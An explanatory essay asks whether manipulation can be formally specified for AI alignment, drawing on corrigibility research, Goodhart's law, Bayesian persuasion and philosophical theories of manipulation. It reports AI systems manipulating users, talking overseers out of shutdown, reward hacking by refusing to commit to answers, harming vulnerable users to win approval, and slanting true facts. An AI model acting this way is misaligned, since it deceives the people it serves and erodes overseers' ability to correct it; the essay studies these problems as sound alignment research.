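# Can Concepts Such as Manipulation Be Specified Formally for AI Alignment?

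## What would it mean to specify a concept like manipulation for an AI?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Many alignment proposals include a rule that the system may inform and advise people but must not manipulate them. Putting that rule into a machine requires a specification of manipulation, which is a statement of the concept precise enough for a machine, or a person following rules, to apply to new cases. Researchers have not agreed on one. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that existing notions tend to be too vague to implement or hard to carry over from one kind of system to another. Researchers also disagree about whether a good specification could exist even in principle.

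*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that shows why manipulation is hard to specify. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Later, Alice routinely eats badly, feels no guilt, and is truly satisfied. She now endorses what the assistant did, but she might have been horrified by it when she made the request. It is hard to say whether the assistant counselled or manipulated her, partly because a friend who told an anxious dieter to relax could have used much the same words.

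Whatever one decides about Alice, the assistant did what its training rewarded, and instructions that sound safer than "satisfy the user" have the same weakness. Suppose an AI is told to maximise the probability of carrying out the user's instructions. *User maximization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, points out that the AI can then affect what those instructions are. Easy instructions are more likely to succeed than hard ones, so the AI scores better by steering the user towards easy ones. In *User manipulation*, the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky states more generally that any goal an AI pursues through people gives it, by default, an incentive to influence those people.

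A third approach is to aim for corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its overseers correct, redirect or shut it down, without trying to influence them against doing so. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, notes that an AI can avoid shutdown by disabling the button or by talking its overseer out of wanting to press it. In the second case, the overseer never gives an order for the AI to disobey.

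*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) puts this into a small model. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent receives its ordinary utility if it keeps running, and a fixed utility for shutting down if they press. In an invented example, honest behaviour is worth 10 if the agent keeps running, and the programmers are equally likely to press or not. Talking them out of pressing always works but reduces the agent's utility by 1. If shutting down is worth 0, honesty has an expected utility of 5 and talking them out of pressing has a utility of 9. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent gains by provoking the programmers into pressing, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting the value of shutting down to exactly 10 removes both incentives in this example, but Soares and colleagues had no proposal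 that met all their requirements. Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reported little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

Soares and colleagues considered penalizing an agent for manipulation but rejected the idea, because an agent that still gains from changing its programmers' minds will look for ways of doing so that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. Arbital's *Corrigibility* calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that never has the incentive, since they see a system that searches for ways to harm its makers as a mistake even if the search fails. If designers do rely on a definition of manipulation, its gaps will matter more than they would in a dictionary, because the agent may have an incentive to find them.

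### Krueger's question

In *Conceptual Analysis for AI Alignment* (2018), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger asked which human concepts people could state this precisely. Some concepts are already mathematical, and programming an AI to handle those is relatively straightforward. Most morally significant concepts are not, and getting an AI to understand all of them would be a daunting task. Krueger suggested using conceptual analysis, the philosophical method of stating what a concept consists in and testing that statement against cases, and sketched a research project based on it.

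Developers might need to specify only a small set of concepts. Krueger mentions an "argument from corrigibility", which holds that these concepts, properly understood, may be enough for "benignment", his word for an AI that is not actively trying to do anything its user does not want. He does not spell the argument out, but it probably draws on Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), which argues that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. A corrigible AI that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better, so it helps with that and builds successors that do the same. On this view, developers need a "good enough formalization" of corrigibility and can correct the AI's understanding of everything else later.

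The argument reduces the number of concepts that must be specified, but manipulation is still one of them, because corrigibility includes not manipulating the overseer. An error about manipulation is also worse than an error about a concept such as fairness, which the overseer can notice and correct. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of manipulation may change the judgment the overseer needs to correct it. Christiano thinks the risk is manageable, because an AI that is considering an action precisely because the action is manipulative should find it easy to predict that the overseer would object. That seems right for blatant cases, but it helps less with Alice, whose objection disappears as the influence takes effect.

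Christiano does not expect anyone to write down a simple, usable specification of corrigibility, and hopes that AI systems will learn it under human supervision. He put the odds at "maybe 50–50" that there is a clean concept that people can articulate in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems. Christiano reports that Yudkowsky disagrees and would not rely on any solution too complicated for people to formalise and check, because an AI that seemed corrigible while weak might apply the same principle differently once it became more intelligent.

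The best result of analysing manipulation would be to find a simple coherent core, Krueger's term for a consistent notion behind the ordinary use of a word. Developers could then try to build algorithms around it. Arbital's entry on corrigibility describes an idea that seems similarly simple from the AI's perspective: the AI should understand that it may be flawed and let less flawed people correct it, without manipulating how they do so. The entry nevertheless lists formalising this idea as an open problem.

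The core might also exist but be too complex for anyone to grasp. Similarly, native English speakers mostly agree about which sentences are acceptable, but nobody has written rules that reproduce all their judgments. A machine might learn such a concept from examples, but people could not read what it had learned and confirm that it was right.

Alternatively, one word may cover several notions, as Krueger illustrates with "number". Cardinal numbers measure how many things there are, and ordinal numbers give positions in an order. The difference is hard to notice with finite collections, but adding one more item after an infinite sequence changes the ordinal and not the cardinal. "Alignment" also seems to cover several notions. The position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies three and argues that work which promotes one can set back another.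 If "manipulation" turned out to cover several notions too, developers could specify each one separately and decide which to forbid.

Finally, the notion itself may be incoherent. People once took "down" to be a single direction throughout the universe, and even the most careful definition of that direction would have been wrong. Byrnes suspects that manipulation is a similarly confused concept. Krueger thought that if the concept had no simple core, developers who wanted an AI to have it would have to fall back on machine learning, at least in the near term.

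Krueger takes a modest position in a reply to Stuart Armstrong's *How much can value learning be disentangled?*, which doubts that anyone can specify manipulation in a useful way. Krueger answered that a specification plausibly exists, which is his default view of all human concepts, but that it is also plausible that none does. He added that failed attempts show only that those attempts failed, and that it is "quite difficult to argue compellingly that no such specification exists". This is logically fair, but it makes the optimistic view hard to refute, and a long enough run of failures ought to count as some evidence against it.

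### Definitions, proxies and True Names

A traditional definition gives conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A condition is necessary if nothing falls under the concept without meeting it, and sufficient if anything that meets it falls under the concept. Being a mammal is necessary for being a dog but not sufficient. A counterexample is a case that the definition classifies differently from considered judgment, and one is enough to refute the definition.

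The guilt trip is the standard counterexample to the idea that manipulation is hidden influence, a view that *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes as the most influential. A parent who says "after all I have done for you" conceals nothing, but most people would still call the remark manipulative, so manipulation does not have to be hidden.

Sufficiency can fail too. For the purposes of a proof, Soares and colleagues considered a manipulative action $a^-$ for which some default action $a^*$ satisfies two inequalities:

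$$v(a^*) > v(a^-) \quad\text{and}\quad p(\text{press}; a^*) > p(\text{press}; a^-).$$

Here $v$ is an action's value to the agent if it keeps running. The agent gives up some of this value to make shutdown less likely. But an agent might also put extra effort into making sure that a subsystem it builds is corrigible, which might reassure the programmers. That action fits the formula, and nobody would call it manipulation. Manipulation also doesn't have to fit the formula, since a lie that doesn't lower $v$ fails the first inequality. Soares and colleagues acknowledged this and never offered the formula as a definition.

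A refuted definition can still be a decent proxy, a measurable stand-in that matches the concept in ordinary cases. More covert influence is on average more manipulative, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy measure but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. The proxy may be good enough for a researcher comparing a thousand advertisements. It is a worse basis for training an AI, because a system penalised only for hidden influence could still manipulate people openly by making them feel guilty.

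This is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, illustrates it in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny, useless ones. When they switched to total weight, it made lumps of steel. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that when researchers trained a legal AI model to score well on surface signs of good legal reasoning, its answers grew longer, used more citations and jargon, and never committed to a conclusion. The paper proves that refusing to commit is the optimal policy if the score measures only surface features and does not penalize abstaining.

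The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains why such failures tend to appear late. Early in training, higher scores go with better work. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that if a proxy leaves out something people care about, optimisation can give up an arbitrarily large amount of it for an arbitrarily small gain in the score.

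A specification need not be perfect. In a comment on his essay, Wentworth says that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is always within $\varepsilon$ of true value, the option that scores highest on the proxy is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best option, because the proxy overrates the winner by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrates the best option by at most $\varepsilon$. Small errors are therefore tolerable even if they occur everywhere, and the damage comes from a definition that is accurate in familiar cases but badly wrong in some unfamiliar one.

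Wentworth calls a formal definition a True Name if it still captures what people meant even under pressure from a strong optimiser. In his security example, engineers want a device whose radio emissions reveal nothing about its internal signals, so they design it to have zero correlation between the two, but this is not enough. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks its square, the correlation is zero, yet anyone who picks up a 0 knows that the internal signal is 0. Zero mutual information better captures the intuitive idea of not leaking, because it means that knowing the emission changes none of the probabilities for the internal signal, so even a clever eavesdropper learns nothing about it. Wentworth's "acid test" for a True Name is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the formal conditions also has the other properties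 people expect of the concept.

The example shows that True Names exist for some concepts. Information was perhaps an easy case, though, because it concerns probabilities from the start, while manipulation concerns what people believe and want.

### Three tests for a specification

Any proposed specification of manipulation therefore has three tests to pass:

1. *Judgment.* It agrees with people's considered judgment about cases, including the awkward ones.
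2. *Optimisation.* It goes on agreeing when a capable system is trying to score well on it.
3. *Implementation.* Developers can build it into a real system and can tell whether they have succeeded.

A definition of manipulation could be correct in every case and still fail the implementation test, because it gives developers nothing to reward in training. The newsletter essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* explains that developers use machine learning to teach current AI systems what is good and bad by trial and error, rather than programming goals into them. Finding out what a system has learned is then a separate and possibly harder problem. Byrnes objects on these grounds to one candidate definition, which counts influence as good if it moves people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection. He says he has no idea what training would produce an AI with that motivation.

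In practice, the optimisation test can find counterexamples that the judgment test misses, because people try a definition on the cases they happen to think of, while an optimiser searches through all the cases it can bring about. In principle, the judgment test could find the same counterexamples, since a definition that fails under optimisation must have had one all along.

Whether a person approves of an influence afterwards is a good test of its acceptability in familiar cases, but a bad objective for an AI. A patient whose doctor talked her into giving up smoking is grateful a year later, and the victim of a swindler is furious once he understands what happened. But an AI that maximises later approval can get it by changing what the person values, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this objective a "carte blanche" for influence. They imagine an AI that can expose a user called Bob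 to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently values exposure at −100, but as a believer he would value it at +100. An AI that maximises Bob's final verdict therefore converts him at the first opportunity, even if it has only one step in which to act. Bob's approval is then not evidence that the influence was good, because the influence produced it.

They also consider it similar to the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people judge a response after reading it. Micah Carroll's talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained a safety-trained model to earn a thumbs-up from users. Its scores rose, but in rare cases it also learned to behave harmfully towards particular vulnerable users, including a man whose stored profile mentioned a methamphetamine addiction.

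## Is influence that is true and informative free of manipulation?

Stuart Armstrong's case against specifying manipulation is largely an argument that the problem can't be solved by letting an AI influence people only by telling them things that are true and that help them understand. That restriction is an obvious response to the example of Bob, whose AI converted him with conspiracy theories. Armstrong imagines a well-meaning AI that knows more than its listener and wants to tell her something important. Like a clever manipulator, it will simplify, leave out details (some of them arguably relevant), stress whatever helps her follow its position and play down whatever would confuse her.

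### Choosing among truths

Influence can be truthful and still manipulative, because a speaker can choose which truths to tell. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, gives the example of an ageing billionaire who is dividing his money among his grandnephews in his will and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He has no time to go through them all, so the valet can change the will by putting a few genuine pictures of one grandnephew, good or bad, on top. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses "paltering" for presenting literally true statements that are intended to mislead.

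Chatbots can palter too. In an experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate information. The restriction helped, and in a sample of conversations where the chatbot had not really tried to promote the conspiracy, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief in the conspiracies still rose significantly overall, because the chatbot could stress suggestive facts, omit their context, or place true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

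Requiring the whole truth would stop the omissions, but Armstrong points out that the order of the facts can manipulate people even when nothing is missing. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language models the same six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary to help someone decide. In one version the model had no stake in the decision, and in the other it worked for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to buy a financial product. Across 160 such scenarios, a check for false or missing facts would find almost nothing wrong with the summaries from models with a goal, which still included about 99% of the facts on both sides. But these models moved favourable facts ahead of adverse ones in roughly a tenth of the possible pairings, and every model described the facts in terms that suited the goal, such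 as "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900.

Every summary has to put some fact first, so Giannouris and colleagues compare each summary with the one the same model writes when it has no goal. This detects a slant, but it doesn't show that the model's usual summary is fair.

### Rewarding understanding

The remaining criterion seems to be whether the listener ends up with a better understanding. It handles some cases well. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested an AI that tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. When the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 13.3 points in one of the versions that allowed evidence. The debunking AI was trying to change people's minds just as much as the chatbot that promoted conspiracies, and both relied largely on accurate claims. Most people would still call only the conspiracy-promoting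 chatbot manipulative, and the obvious difference is that its listeners ended up further from the truth.

Armstrong agrees that better understanding seems to be the only difference between explanation and manipulation. But he objects that understanding is hard to measure, and that rewarding it gives the AI the goal of producing a particular state of mind in someone. Such a reward depends only on the result, whereas people ordinarily judge manipulation by the means used. It can even favour lying. In *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017), Armstrong asks whether an AI should compensate for human biases by giving people inaccurate information that leaves them with a more accurate impression. For example, a driver might always assume he will arrive ten minutes sooner than his navigation app predicts. If the app calculates that a journey will take 40 minutes, it has to lie and tell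 him 50 for him to believe the right figure.

One could instead build an AI that doesn't care what people end up thinking. Byrnes considers this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* and rejects it, because he doubts that a humanlike AI could explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood. He wants an AI that notices where people are confused and works out how to correct them. Beliefs and desires are entangled, so an AI that influences people's beliefs will also influence their desires. If Byrnes is right, influence can't be manipulative just because it aims at a state of mind, since good explanation requires that aim.

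A commenter raised a similar point with Armstrong, arguing that teachers aim at their students' understanding and seem to measure it well enough, yet nobody thinks this makes them manipulators. Armstrong replied that some religious groups do regard secular education as indoctrination, and that deciding who is right requires some of one's own values. He added that greater understanding tends to change people's values, for example by making them more individualist and less respectful of tradition. He likes those changes but can see why others object. His answer is fair for a school's influence as a whole but less convincing for a particular lesson, since a teacher can find out whether a pupil can solve an equation without settling any dispute about religion.

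Armstrong had designed an exam for this purpose. One AI explains a subject to a person and earns a reward if the person then answers a question correctly. The question comes at random from a list too long to memorise, so the AI can't just supply the answers. Another AI puts the question into plain language, since it may be too technical for the person. This second AI doesn't know the answer and can't see what the person has learned, so it can't hint at the right answer. The list also contains the negation of every question, so a person who always answers "no" is right only half the time.

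The exam would catch some misleading truths. In Armstrong's example, an AI truthfully says that a plan will reduce the incidence of cancer but doesn't mention that this is because everyone will be dead. A person who understood the plan could say how many people would survive it. But a commenter described how the AIs could cheat. The explaining AI has the person memorise a row of imaginary objects that encodes useful information, and the translating AI turns a technical question into something like "is the third object a warm colour?" The person can then answer correctly without understanding the plan. Armstrong granted that this could work, though he thought it brittle because the two AIs would need to share an exact code. School exams work partly because few teachers have the ability or the motive to cheat this way.

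### True data that worsens a choice

Krueger argues that even a perfect measure of understanding would not be enough. His example is a two-armed bandit, a standard model of choice in which a person picks between two slot-machine arms without knowing their average payouts. The person expects 1 from arm A and 2 from arm B, with a variance of 1 around each estimate. The true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. She is too optimistic about both arms, but she ranks them correctly and chooses B.

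Someone now shows her a large number of genuine results from arm B and none from arm A. She correctly learns that B pays about 2/3. The total squared error of her two estimates falls from

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2+\left(2-\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2\approx 2.03 \quad\text{to}\quad \left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2=0.25.$$

She understands the machine much better than before. But she still expects 1 from arm A, so she switches to it and loses 1/6 per turn on average.

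This takes very little data. If single results also vary around the true average with a variance of 1, then after $n$ results that average 2/3, her estimate for arm B is

$$\frac{2+\tfrac{2}{3}n}{1+n}.$$

Three results bring it down to exactly 1, which is a tie with arm A. A fourth brings it to 0.93, and she switches.

Besides the squared error, the error in her estimate of the difference between the arms also falls, and only that difference matters to her choice. She used to think that B was better by 1 and now thinks it is worse by 1/3. B is really better by 1/6, so her error has fallen from 5/6 to 1/2, even though her new estimate has the wrong sign.

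If she keeps playing, she will soon recover. After three more turns on arm A that average 1/2, her estimate of it falls to 0.625, and she goes back to B. A person choosing an operation or a house may not get the chance to try again.

Krueger argues that doing this to someone intentionally should count as a form of manipulation. That seems right if he also had data on arm A and withheld it. But someone who had results only for arm B and shared them in good faith would have sent the same message without manipulating anyone.

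### A judge who knows how she is being steered

The woman at the slot machine takes the data at face value. She might be harder to mislead if she wondered why she was hearing about only one arm. But *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that even a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what the speaker is doing can be steered.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge wants only to reach the right verdict, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full result.

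If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. His best choice is a less precise investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 defendants is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts them all.

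| Investigation (100 defendants) | Convicted | Innocent but convicted | Guilty but acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Neither fact helps her, because convicting is still a reasonable response to the evidence in front of her. Rational updating requires only that her estimates of guilt after seeing the evidence average out to her original one, and they do: $0.4\times 0+0.6\times 0.5=0.3$. This lets the prosecutor make the evidence just strong enough to convict. If the judge required 90% certainty, he could get only about 33 convictions per 100 defendants, about 3 of them of innocent people.

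The result depends on the prosecutor being unable to hide or distort what he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this assumption is often realistic. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Tobacco companies that commission outside studies of smoking may find it hard to suppress the results, but they can limit how precise the studies are.

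It is not obvious that the prosecutor manipulates the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe him as acting "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit", but their mathematics does not depend on that word. He does not deceive the judge, her beliefs become more accurate on average, and she reaches as many correct verdicts as she would have without him. The 30 innocent defendants whom she convicts have the clearest complaint, and it is against a system that lets one side design the tests.

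The same conduct would look worse in an AI assistant. A judge expects a prosecutor to be partisan, but someone who asks an AI to find out whether a medicine is safe expects it to run the most informative test it can. If the AI chose a less informative test because it was more likely to win the person's agreement, it would let them down even if it reported every result. Whether influence is manipulative therefore seems to depend partly on what the listener can reasonably expect from the speaker, which the evidence alone does not show.

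In *bayesian persuasion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli connects this model with worries about persuasive AI, but expects that defining the set of possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most real cases. A courtroom model avoids that difficulty because it has only two states, guilty and innocent.

### Defining what is allowed

The commenter who brought up teachers also suggested that developers define permitted explanation instead of manipulation, and forbid everything else. Computer security experts generally consider it safer to reject by default than to accept by default. Leaving something off a list of permitted tactics only blocks a harmless explanation, whereas manipulation can get through if it is missing from a list of forbidden ones.

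This is an advantage only if nothing on the permitted list can be used to manipulate. Armstrong thinks explanation can be defined but is not confident that "explanation with no manipulation" can be. In a comment on Armstrong's essay about the valet, Wei Dai describes an AI that openly offers to set out the best arguments for and against changing the user's mind on a moral question. The AI is honest, but it gives some kinds of argument too much weight, and its efforts to be clear also make it very convincing. The user could ask many questions, receive honest answers and still adopt a mistaken view. The AI's influence here looks more like bad advice than manipulation, but a rule that permits sincere explanation would permit it.

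The commenter's more specific proposal was to choose facts by their value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before she decides:

$$\text{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid s]\right]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)].$$

Here $s$ is what she might learn, $a$ is an action and $u$ is her utility. The last term is the utility she expects if she acts now, and the term before it is the utility she expects if she learns $s$ and then acts. An AI could estimate this from a rough model of her present beliefs and preferences. That partly answers Armstrong's complaint about aiming at mental states, because the AI would not be rewarded for the mental state she ends up in. An AI rewarded whenever a student pressed a button marked "interesting" might look for a "fact" that triggered a seizure and made him hit the button, but an AI that chose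 facts by their estimated value to him would have no reason to do so.

Krueger had three objections. The test seems to count any unhelpful information as manipulation, but telling someone a truth that only makes her sadder doesn't seem manipulative, though he allowed that one could argue otherwise. It also makes manipulation a matter of how useful the information is, while manipulation seemed to him different in kind. Finally, the value of information is calculated from the listener's own beliefs, so it is never negative, even though a speaker who knows more than she does may be able to see that a particular fact will hurt her.

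The bandit example shows how serious the last objection is. By the woman's own beliefs, learning arm B's exact average is worth about 0.083 per turn, the same as learning arm A's, so she cannot use the test to find out that the data on arm B will mislead her. Learning both averages is worth about 0.20, so a speaker required to give the most valuable information available would have to disclose both. But anyone who said less than they could would also violate that rule, which is Krueger's first objection again.

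Krueger suggested requiring only that the value be positive. The prosecutor could satisfy that rule while losing only one conviction. His preferred investigation is worth nothing to the judge, since she reaches 70 correct verdicts with or without it. If it pointed to guilt for 29 innocent people instead of 30, she would reach 71 correct verdicts, the value would be positive, and he would still get 59 convictions.

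The speaker could instead use his own knowledge to predict whether a fact will leave the listener better off. Krueger mentions this version but says he does not like it. One reason to agree with him is that this version would let an AI withhold any truth it expected people to handle badly.

### What Armstrong's argument proves

We can prove that a whole class of definitions fails by finding two cases that are the same in every respect those definitions can refer to, but that we judge differently on reflection. Armstrong's examples come close to doing this for definitions based only on the message. A valet who sincerely thought certain photos were representative could hand over the same pile as one who wanted to disinherit a grandnephew. The bandit example comes just as close for definitions that also depend on whether the listener's beliefs became more accurate, since an honest informer and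 a schemer can send the listener the same data with the same effect.

These pairs still differ in other ways, such as what the speaker was trying to achieve and what he knowingly left out. A definition can refer to these differences, so Armstrong has not shown that no definition works. As Krueger replied, Armstrong showed only that naive attempts fail. Armstrong's own conclusion was fairly cautious. He wrote that manipulation "might not" be possible to specify usefully, and he thought that banning extreme tactics could still help.

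Armstrong's more important claim is that any working definition will have to include some human values, though not all of them. He says much the same about AI designed to have a low impact on the world. In the valet example, a fair selection of photos has to be representative of something, and whether that should be the grandnephews' kindness or their willingness to flatter depends on what the billionaire cares about, which he may not know himself. If Armstrong is right, a specification of manipulation could exist and still not save developers much work, because they would have to specify some of those values first.

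## What is manipulation, and is it one thing?

Two people can give someone the same true facts, and only one of them may be manipulating her. Philosophers have therefore looked for the difference in how an influence works, what it does to a person's thinking, or what the influencer is trying to achieve. They study everyday influence such as flattery and guilt trips, although the free-will literature uses "manipulation" to mean reprogramming most of a person's mind.

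Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. Few philosophers answer both at once by defining manipulation as wrongful influence, much as murder is wrongful killing. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a hidden bomb seems to be manipulating her, but he also seems justified. The definition also wouldn't help in a specification, because an AI would have to know which influences are wrongful before it could apply the definition.

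Six everyday cases bring out most of the disagreement between the theories:

- *Subliminal advert.* A cinema flashes "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience buys more Coke. (Real subliminal adverts almost certainly have much less power than this.)
- *Guilt trip.* A mother dislikes a trivial decision that is none of her business. She asks how her daughter can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter sees through it, feels guilty and gives in.
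- *Nagging.* A teenager asks for a new phone again and again until a parent buys one.
- *Smoking warning.* A cigarette packet carries a photo of a diseased lung. The smoker already knows the facts.
- *Default option.* An employer enrols new staff in a pension plan that it believes is good for them. They can leave by ticking a box, but few do.
- *Selective true facts.* Armstrong's valet puts genuine but unflattering photos of one grandnephew on top of the pile to get him cut out of the will.

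Most people would probably call the advert, the guilt trip and the valet's selection manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats nagging as a clear case, and it reports the view that graphic smoking warnings are not obviously manipulative, even when they add no information. Philosophers disagree about whether setting a default is manipulative. Defenders of such "nudges" point out that somebody has to arrange the choice somehow. Noggle replies that a passenger on a packed train can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

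### Bypassing or undermining reason

Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, so it is natural to think that it gets past a person's reason. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the philosopher Shlomo Cohen calls this the most popular account, usually stated as the view that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's rational decision-making.

The subliminal advert is the ideal example of bypassing, because nobody in the cinema deliberates about a message they haven't noticed. But if bypassing requires that the person not deliberate at all, hardly anything else qualifies. The daughter thinks about whether to give in to her mother, and the parent thinks about whether to buy the phone.

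On a looser version, manipulation is any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons. This includes guilt trips and nagging, but also the smoking warning, a smile for a clerk and a good suit at a job interview. Cohen thinks it would even make all speech manipulative. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a sneer, and the listener works out which from the speaker's tone and manner, neither of which is an argument. One could reply that feelings are part of good reasoning, so an appeal to them can be rational. But deciding which appeals to feeling are rational is nearly the same problem as deciding which influences are manipulative, which the theory was meant to solve.

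Manipulation doesn't have to subvert reason either. The philosopher Moti Gorin imagines a man called Jacques who firmly believes that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments for atheism. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and ends his life. Jacques reasoned as he should, and James used that reasoning to manipulate him.

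Gorin's own definition tries to cover such cases. It says that A manipulates B into doing something if A deliberately influences B to do it, without coercion, and at least one of these conditions holds:

1. A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B has sufficient reason, but that reason is not what motivates A.
3. B's reason does motivate A, but A gets B to act for some other reason.
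4. A uses a means of influence that doesn't reliably track reasons, such as background music or a powerful default.

James meets the first condition or the second, depending on whether he thinks Jacques has a good reason to die. But the fourth condition also covers a friendly pat on the shoulder for a colleague having a bad day.

Cohen uses two versions of a story to show a subtler problem with the conditions about motive. In one, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that she would make useful contacts there, while privately hoping that she'll bring a friend of hers whom he likes. Cohen doesn't think this is manipulation, because David answered her question honestly. In the other version, Dina is attracted to David, he knows it, and he approaches her with the same advice. Cohen thinks this is manipulation. David's hidden motive is the same both times,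 and nothing in Gorin's definition suggests that it matters who started the conversation. People can apply the definition sensibly only because they already have a sense of what manipulation is, and a machine would lack that sense.

Two other philosophers define manipulation by the harm it does to someone's thinking. Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo says a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. The smoking warning doesn't meet either definition if the photo helps the smoker take a real danger seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "reasons" can mean many things, including what is actually good for a person, what seems good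 to her and what is morally right. Alice, whose AI assistant soothed her worries about her diet, had a reason to eat well and perhaps also a reason to stop worrying. Nobody can apply Renzo's definition to the assistant without first deciding how much each reason counts.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits the subliminal advert and the valet. It also fits a surgeon who tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate, because fewer would agree to it if they heard that it had a 10% death rate.

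Nagging is an even clearer counterexample to the definition than the guilt trip, since nagging that nobody noticed wouldn't work. A defender could say instead that the manipulator hides an intention. Radim Bělohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. That is true of Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while planning to destroy him, but the teenager's intention is obvious. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator be able to plausibly deny his intention. But as Noggle says, it isn't obvious that nagging works, or counts as manipulation, only when the nagger could deny it.

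Bělohrad's other defence is that openly irresistible influence is really coercion. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, replies that this would excuse too much, since an adulterer could escape all blame by showing that someone had openly seduced him. Drug companies often hire attractive sales representatives, and doctors know why, but nobody thinks the companies coerce doctors who prescribe more of their drugs. Cohen adds that knowing about an influence normally gives a person more control over it. If open seduction were coercion, hidden seduction would count as coercion even more clearly, and little would be left to call manipulation.

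These cases also count against relying on disclosure as a safeguard for AI. Cohen mentions "open-label" placebos, which doctors give to patients while telling them that the pills are placebos. Growing evidence suggests that they still work. Similarly, an AI could announce that it was about to flatter someone, and the flattery might still work.

### Trickery and mistakes

Noggle's early paper *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from deception. A liar tries to give someone a false belief, and the standard for beliefs is truth. Desires, emotions and attention have standards too. For example, fear should fit the danger, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Noggle defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of such standards. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him both a false belief and unjustified jealousy.

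This account explains the difference between the guilt trip and the smoking warning, because the daughter feels more guilt than a trivial decision deserves, while the smoker's fear fits the danger. Noggle suggests asking whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the situation in which the person decides. The account also explains how true statements can manipulate, since the valet intends the photos to give the billionaire a false impression.

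Pressure is harder to explain. Teenagers who tell a friend that they'll laugh at him unless he smokes may be telling the truth, and his fear of their laughter may be reasonable. Nobody has tricked him, but peer pressure seems like a standard example of manipulation.

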